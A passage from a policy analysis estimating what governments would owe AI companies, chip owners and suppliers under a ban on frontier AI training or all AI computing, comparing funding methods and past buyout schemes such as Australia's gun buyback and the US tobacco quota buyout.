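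Much of the current debate is about whether to restrict open-weight models at all. In July 2026 technology companies asked the US government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", and more than 230 companies and organisations eventually signed the request, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*. *Responsibility follows control*, by a supporter of open weights, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting a ban but supported mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* also rejects a ban, but argues that developers of open models should have the same duty to reduce risks as everyone else. As of October, the United States had not banned Chinese open-weight models (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese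 Open-Weight Models*).

A ban might also raise free-speech objections that compensation wouldn't resolve. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but still recommends that any licensing system include speech protections.

Governments have far more control before a model is published. *Beyond the Binary* recommends staged release for the most capable models, in which only approved researchers can download the weights or use the model in a closed environment. A government could pay a developer to keep its weights private, but other developers could then threaten to publish theirs unless they were paid too. Prohibiting the publication of models above a stated level of capability would be safer, with compensation considered only for developers that had made binding commitments, before the reference date,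 to publish.

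## The total bill and who would pay it

A US ban that stopped frontier training but left existing AI services running might cost about $200 billion to $500 billion in compensation. Buying out most of the country's AI computing would cost $1.1 trillion to $1.5 trillion, and buying the two largest independent developers as well would bring the total above $3 trillion. These figures are rough because companies rarely report how much of their spending on buildings and equipment is for AI, and nobody knows how far a ban would lower the value of what owners keep.

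### Five layers of cost

#### Chips and other equipment

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Its figures imply that they spent about $250 billion in 2024 and, if spending grew at a steady rate, about $430 billion in 2025. Chips and other equipment make up around 80 percent of a data centre's cost, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026).

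The table applies that share to each year's spending and writes the equipment off over five years, as if companies had bought everything in the middle of the year.

| Year of purchase | Total spending | Equipment (80%) | Written-down value at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $250 billion | $200 billion | $100 billion |
| 2025 | $430 billion | $344 billion | $241 billion |
| 2026 | $730 billion | $584 billion | $526 billion |
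| Total | $1,410 billion | $1,128 billion | $867 billion |

The total of about $870 billion is too high because it includes warehouses and ordinary servers, but it also leaves out every owner except the four companies counted. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, puts 2026 spending by five technology companies at up to $828 billion, so adding a fifth company would raise the estimate by roughly a tenth. Writing the equipment off over six years would raise the total only to about $910 billion, because companies bought most of the equipment in 2026.

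If the government banned only large training runs, owners would keep their chips, but the chips would lose part of their value. Frontier developers used 38 percent of the chips in operation at the end of 2025. If those chips lost a third of their value and the rest lost nothing, the cost would be about $110 billion. If companies that could no longer do large training runs offered their chips for other work, and this lowered the value of every chip by a third, the cost would be $290 billion.

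Very little of this money would go to Anthropic or OpenAI, which rent most of their chips. Anthropic spent only $482 million on buildings and equipment in the first half of 2026.

#### Data centres that keep other uses

The remaining 20 percent of spending, about $280 billion over three years, paid for buildings, land and power supplies. These would still be useful for other kinds of computing, though many would be larger than anyone needed. If a full shutdown cut their value by a quarter to a half, the cost would be $70 billion to $140 billion. Under a ban on training alone, they would stay in use and the government would owe little or nothing for them.

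#### Cancelled supply contracts

Developers and cloud companies have promised to buy far more computing than they now use. The best evidence is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, which it filed on 26 October and amended a week later. The amended filing lists $895.4 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing. About half falls due by 2030 and most of the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Some $213.8 billion of the total is under arrangements that Anthropic or a supplier could end, or that start only if certain conditions are met. Another $150 billion to $175 billion may follow under contracts without a fixed price.

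The government shouldn't pay anyone $895.4 billion. If a ban ended the contracts, Anthropic would save that money. Its suppliers would lose the income but avoid the cost of building and running data centres they no longer needed. Their loss would be what they had already spent and couldn't recover, plus some profit.

A government that compensated every company for its broken contracts would also pay for the same data centre several times, because the contracts form a chain. Anthropic has promised Google about $121.3 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), and Google has promised money to builders, power companies and equipment makers so that it can serve customers such as Anthropic.

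One way to avoid this is to count only the commitments of the companies that build data centres. The five largest have committed more than $3 trillion to leases, buildings, energy and equipment, according to الاقتصادية's *شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى تخصص 3 تريليونات دولار للإنفاق على الذكاء الاصطناعي*. If cancelling these commitments left suppliers with unrecoverable costs of 5 to 10 percent of that total, the bill would be $150 billion to $300 billion. Under a ban on training alone, companies might cancel half as much, and the bill would be $75 billion to $150 billion. Both percentages are guesses, and officials would need to read the contracts to improve on them.

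#### Three years of lost profit

Under the Dutch method of paying for three years of estimated income, AI developers could receive nothing. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025 and a further loss of about $1.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI reportedly lost $20.92 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors.

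Anthropic would have good reason to prefer adjusted operating income as the measure, because it leaves out stock-based pay and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. That figure was $2.46 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives this as a margin of 15 percent. The table shows three years of lost profit under different assumptions.

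| Assumption | Payment to Anthropic for three years |
|---|---|
| Average operating result since the start of 2025 | $0 |
| Adjusted income stays at its third-quarter level | $30 billion |
| Revenue doubles every year at the same 15% margin | $140 billion |

Doubling is a plausible assumption for a company whose revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, though growth had already slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. The middle figure is a reasonable upper limit for a scheme that pays for established income. Anthropic used about a fifth of the computing power of the five leading developers at the end of 2025, so if the others earned as much per chip, the total would be about $150 billion. That estimate is probably high, given OpenAI's losses.

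#### Full company value

Investors pay for profits they expect many years from now, so buying a company costs far more than three years of its income. Anthropic's share sale on 18 November valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). That is about 150 times its adjusted income at the third-quarter rate. Investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March.

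The reference date would matter even more here than it does for chips. Anthropic was worth $965 billion in May (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI*, 2026). Its shares closed 17 percent above the sale price on their first day of trading (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), which put the company at about $1.75 trillion. Moving the reference date from May to late November would raise the price of this one company by almost $800 billion.

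Part of a company's value is cash, which a ban wouldn't destroy. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash before the share sale (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Subtracting that leaves about $1.4 trillion for Anthropic and $2.2 trillion for the two companies together. A government that bought all of Anthropic's shares would also take over a company with $895.4 billion of commitments, and would have to negotiate an exit from them.

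The estimate leaves out Google DeepMind and the AI divisions of Meta and SpaceX because their parent companies' share prices also reflect other businesses.

### What would stop and what could continue

| Layer | Training stops, services continue | All AI computing stops |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and other equipment | $110–290 billion | $870 billion |
| Buildings and power supplies | $0 | $70–140 billion |
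| Cancelled supply contracts | $75–150 billion | $150–300 billion |
| Three years of lost profit | $0–75 billion | $0–150 billion |
| Total | $185–515 billion | $1.1–1.5 trillion |
| Total with full value of Anthropic and OpenAI in place of lost profit | – | $3.3–3.5 trillion |

The lost-profit figure in the middle column is based on the assumption that developers would lose at most half their income, but they might lose none at first. A company that stopped training would save the cost of training and no longer have to compete with rivals' newer models. Anthropic said that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts had reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. A ban could easily make its existing business more profitable for a year or two, until customers had less use for ageing models.

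Shareholders would still lose heavily if a government banned training but allowed existing services to continue. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI systems help build their successors, and the company expects to fall behind if it doesn't. A training ban would rule out that plan. An investor who paid $83 for a share was mostly paying for models that nobody has built yet, so the government would face claims for most of the share price. Courts would decide whether it has to pay them, and their decision could change the bill by more than $1 trillion.

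The next table compares these totals with those of the four earlier programmes. To make them comparable, it shows every total as a share of US gross domestic product (GDP) in 2026, assumed to be about $32 trillion.

| Programme | Cost in late-2026 dollars | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific groundfish | $82 million | 0.0003% |
| Dutch mink farms | At least $260 million | 0.0008% |
| Australian guns | $460 million | 0.0014% |
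| US tobacco quotas | $14.4 billion | 0.045% |
| AI, training stops | $185–515 billion | 0.6–1.6% |
| AI, all computing stops | $1.1–1.5 trillion | 3.4–4.6% |
| AI, with full value of two companies | $3.3–3.5 trillion | 10–11% |

Even the cheapest AI scheme would cost about 13 times as much as the tobacco buyout. The closest precedent relative to the size of the economy is Denmark's compensation for mink farmers, later estimated at 29.5 billion kroner, or a little over 1 percent of GDP.

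The AI industry is unusually large for something a government might close. In *After the AI Crash*, a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Ramzanali (2026) notes that the largest cloud companies were on course to invest a larger share of GDP in 2026 than the United States spent at the peak of the Apollo programme or the interstate highways. He also writes that if AI investment fell suddenly, construction firms would lose work, companies that rent out chips would fail, and pension funds would lose money on shares and loans. None of the layers above covers those losses, so an AI scheme that compensated dependent businesses, as Denmark's mink scheme did, would cost more.

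### Ways to fund it

#### General taxation

The one-year tax for Australia's gun buyback cost an average earner about A$70. A $1.1 trillion bill would cost each of the roughly 130 million US households about $8,500, and the training-only scheme would cost each $1,400 to $4,000. A government would borrow most of the larger sum rather than collect it in one year. An important advantage of taxes over the other methods is that the money doesn't depend on how the AI industry fares after the ban.

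#### A levy on AI services that stay legal

Congress charged the tobacco buyout to cigarette makers. A similar levy on AI could work only if there were still AI services to tax, so it suits a ban on training that leaves existing services running, but would raise almost nothing after a full shutdown.

This example assumes that the government wants to recover a compensation bill of $350 billion, the middle of the training-only range, through a ten-year levy on sales of lawful AI services. It also assumes that those sales total $150 billion in the levy's first year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion is equivalent to $68 billion a year. The levy rate the government needs depends on how sales change after the first year.

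| Yearly change in sales | Sales over ten years | Levy needed to raise $350 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Fall of 20% | $670 billion | 52% |
| No change | $1.5 trillion | 23% |
| Growth of 20% | $3.9 trillion | 9% |

A 9 percent levy looks manageable. At 23 percent, the levy would exceed Anthropic's adjusted margin, so companies would have to raise prices, and at 52 percent many customers would stop buying. Some would run open-weight models on their own machines and pay nothing. A levy designed to raise a fixed sum every year, like the tobacco levy, would take a growing share of sales in a shrinking market. If sales fell by 20 percent a year, the $35 billion due in the eighth year would exceed the industry's total sales.

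It is hard to say which row is most likely. Without new models, the services would gradually become less attractive, and many of the newest uses depend on each model being better than the last. But businesses have only begun to use existing models, and sales were still growing quickly in late 2026. Officials could find out by starting with a low rate, say 10 percent, and covering any shortfall from general taxes. They would need that tax money available anyway, because they might later have to ban running some models as well as training them, and the levy would then lose much of its income at once.

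The levy would be fairly easy to collect. In the first nine months of 2026, 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who paid by usage, so the company already collects the usage data a tax office would need. The levy should also cover cloud companies that host open-weight models. Otherwise it would push customers towards models that are harder to control.

#### Repayment by the firms that remain

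A loan repaid by the remaining firms, as in the Pacific fishery, would work poorly for a training ban because the companies receiving compensation would also be the ones remaining in business. OpenAI, for example, would have to repay its own compensation.

Recovering the money from chip owners makes more sense if the government buys some chips and leaves others in use. The remaining owners could charge higher rents, and a fee on those rents could repay part of the purchase. The government would need its money back quickly, though, because most of today's chips will be out of date in far less than the 30 years the fishing loan ran.

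#### Instalments over ten years

Spreading $1.1 trillion over ten equal yearly payments would cost $110 billion a year, or about 0.3 percent of GDP. Discounted at 5 percent a year, with the first payment due a year after owners gave up their equipment, the payments would be worth about $850 billion at the time of the handover. Unless the government added interest, the delay would amount to a price cut of more than a fifth.

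Tobacco farmers could sell their instalments to banks, and large companies could do the same. The companies most at risk are those that borrowed to buy chips, because they would have to keep repaying their lenders after the chips stopped bringing in rent. Ramzanali points out that much of this lending comes from pension and insurance funds, so a slow scheme could spread the losses to people who have never owned shares in an AI company. A government could avoid this by paying off secured loans immediately and spreading only the owners' share over ten years.

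#### Public ownership of the data centres

The government could keep the data centres it buys and earn money from them. Ramzanali proposes something similar for the aftermath of a market crash, when he expects some companies that rent out chips to become insolvent. Courts might then auction their data centres, and federal and state governments could buy them cheaply and run a "public cloud". He suggests that the national laboratories could manage it, perhaps through an existing federal pilot that gives researchers access to computing. He also warns public bidders not to push up the price by competing with one another.

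The government would get the discount only if it bought at prices that had crashed after the ban. If it paid pre-ban prices, the rents would probably be lower than those prices had assumed. Public ownership would still recover some of the cost, and it would make inspection simpler because the operator would have no reason to hide anything from its own government.

It would also give the government a financial interest in loosening the ban. Two former officials raised a similar concern when the US government took a stake in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, asking whether policymakers would act "as national stewards or as corporate shareholders" (quoted in Avi-Yonah, *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*). A finance ministry that earned $50 billion a year from AI computing might well support a higher limit on training. Handing the data centres to an agency whose budget didn't depend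 on the rents would reduce that incentive.

### Should governments pay AI companies?

The published proposals for a ban contain very little about money. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour set out the campaign group ControlAI's case for a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence but don't mention compensation. Scher and colleagues would let governments buy chips from willing owners but set no price. Most arguments about paying AI companies therefore come from debates about bailouts and public ownership.

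#### The case against paying

Ramzanali argues that Congress should not bail out AI companies or their lenders after a crash, and that any help should give the public something in return, such as shares. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose turning failed developers into public agencies, with no "golden parachute" for executives or investors. Both arguments concern companies that lost money through their own decisions, but a ban would also close profitable businesses, so the arguments don't transfer directly.

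Most of the equipment money would go to cloud companies, whose chips are also used to select advertisements and store hospital records. Compensation could still reward developers for building something dangerous, which is a more relevant objection and appeals to anyone who thinks they knew the risks. A government that wanted to avoid this could pay in full for chips and buildings and nothing for expected profits.

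#### The Sanders bill

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would require any company with at least $200 million a year in AI sales to give half of its shares to a public fund without compensation. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business. An independent commission would run the fund and pay out 5 percent of its value each year, partly in direct payments to the public. Sanders expects the fund to hold $7 trillion, which implies that the companies are worth about $14 trillion. Buying them outright at that price would cost about 44 percent of US GDP.

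Sanders argues that AI companies built their models from other people's writing, art and code, mostly without permission or payment. If he is right, the companies never had a full right to some of what they own, which would be a reason to pay them less under a ban.

*Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, posted on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, objects that shares are private property and that the Constitution requires the government to pay for them if it takes them. The post argues that calling the seizure a tax makes no difference, because otherwise a government could take half of anyone's house and call that a tax too. It responds to the argument that AI is built on other people's work by saying that almost every product relies on earlier knowledge, and that writers and artists whose work was misused can sue.

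This is a strong argument for paying owners when a government takes their chips or shares for itself. It is weaker when a ban lets owners keep them, and the post recommends restricting dangerous uses of AI rather than taking the companies. A government that wants to spend less therefore has another reason to limit how owners use their chips instead of buying them.

Avi-Yonah, a tax professor who supports more public control, raises practical problems with taking shares. AI companies rarely pay dividends, so the government would have to sell its shares to raise money, and would lose its influence as it sold them. Voters might also blame the government for any harm the companies caused. He would prefer a "golden share", which gives the government power over major decisions without half the ownership. A government could use one to enforce a training limit from inside a company, at little cost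 to the other shareholders beyond that of the limit itself.

#### Paying for cooperation

Compensating AI companies could build public support for a ban, which was Jim Leitzel's argument for paying Australia's gun owners. Musser argues that it could also protect the law in court. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to publish general information about their training data, arguing that the state was taking its trade secrets without payment. A federal court refused to block the law in March 2026 because xAI hadn't shown that it threatened any actual secret, and the company appealed. A ban would take much more from AI companies than this law does, so they would very likely sue over that too.

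Payment could also discourage companies from leaving. Leahy and Alfour warn that if the United States acted alone, its companies could move their work to countries such as the United Arab Emirates. The government could make compensation conditional on keeping staff, chips and models within the countries that had joined the ban. To enforce this condition, it could hold back the last instalment for several years.

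#### Companies that warned of the danger

The chief executives of several leading developers have said publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe. A government might argue that these companies, and anyone who bought their shares, should have expected a ban. None of the writers above makes this argument, but it resembles the Dutch courts' view that mink farmers could have foreseen the ban on mink farming. Anthropic also told investors in its amended prospectus that it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", a threshold in its safety policy.

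Paying less to companies that had warned about risks would give every company a reason to keep quiet about them. It would also favour developers that had dismissed the danger over those that had published evidence of it. A fairer rule would set one date for everyone, such as the day a legislature first debated a ban, after which no investor in any AI company could claim that a ban was unexpected.

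### Foreign owners and movable chips

Some of the compensation would go abroad. GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, helped lead one of Anthropic's funding rounds, and since November anyone with access to the US stock market has been able to buy the company's shares. Paying the company is much simpler than paying each shareholder, but US taxpayers would then be sending money to a foreign government. Excluding foreign shareholders would invite other countries to do the same to American investors, who own a lot of property abroad.

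If each government paid for the chips on its own territory, a small country that had attracted large foreign-owned data centres could face a bill it could not afford. For example, 500,000 H100s at the August 2026 price would cost about $13 billion, or about a quarter of the yearly output of a country with a GDP of $50 billion. If the owners' home governments paid instead, most of the cost would shift to the United States, which has also received most of the profits.

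Even between rich countries, differences in price would encourage owners to move chips to whichever country paid more. If one government paid $25,900 for an H100 and its neighbour paid $18,000, an owner with 10,000 chips in the second country could earn an extra $79 million, minus freight, by moving them before the ban. The government that paid the fair price would end up buying its neighbour's chips. Australia's states agreed on uniform prices for guns in 1996 for this reason, and the incentive to move AI chips would be stronger because they are worth far more per kilogram.

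A common price list in a single currency would remove most of the incentive. The countries would also need to limit payment to chips on their territory on the reference date, and to check customs records for anything that arrived later. A shared fund, with contributions based on GDP, would help countries that couldn't afford the common price.

The United States and China would find it hard to agree even on a common price list, because export controls have made Nvidia's chips scarce and expensive in China. Chinese owners would consider the American price far too low, while a list based on Chinese prices would overpay everyone else and reward smuggling. The two governments could agree on the American price and let China add to it from its own budget, provided the extra payment went only to owners who had registered their chips in China before the talks became public.

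The strongest competition for the chips would come from buyers in countries that refused to join. They could still use the chips to train large models, so they might pay more than any compensation scheme. Leahy and Alfour propose that an agreement take effect only once enough countries have signed, which would leave fewer such buyers. The members would still have to stop chips from leaving during the negotiations, when owners would know a ban was coming and could still sell to anyone.
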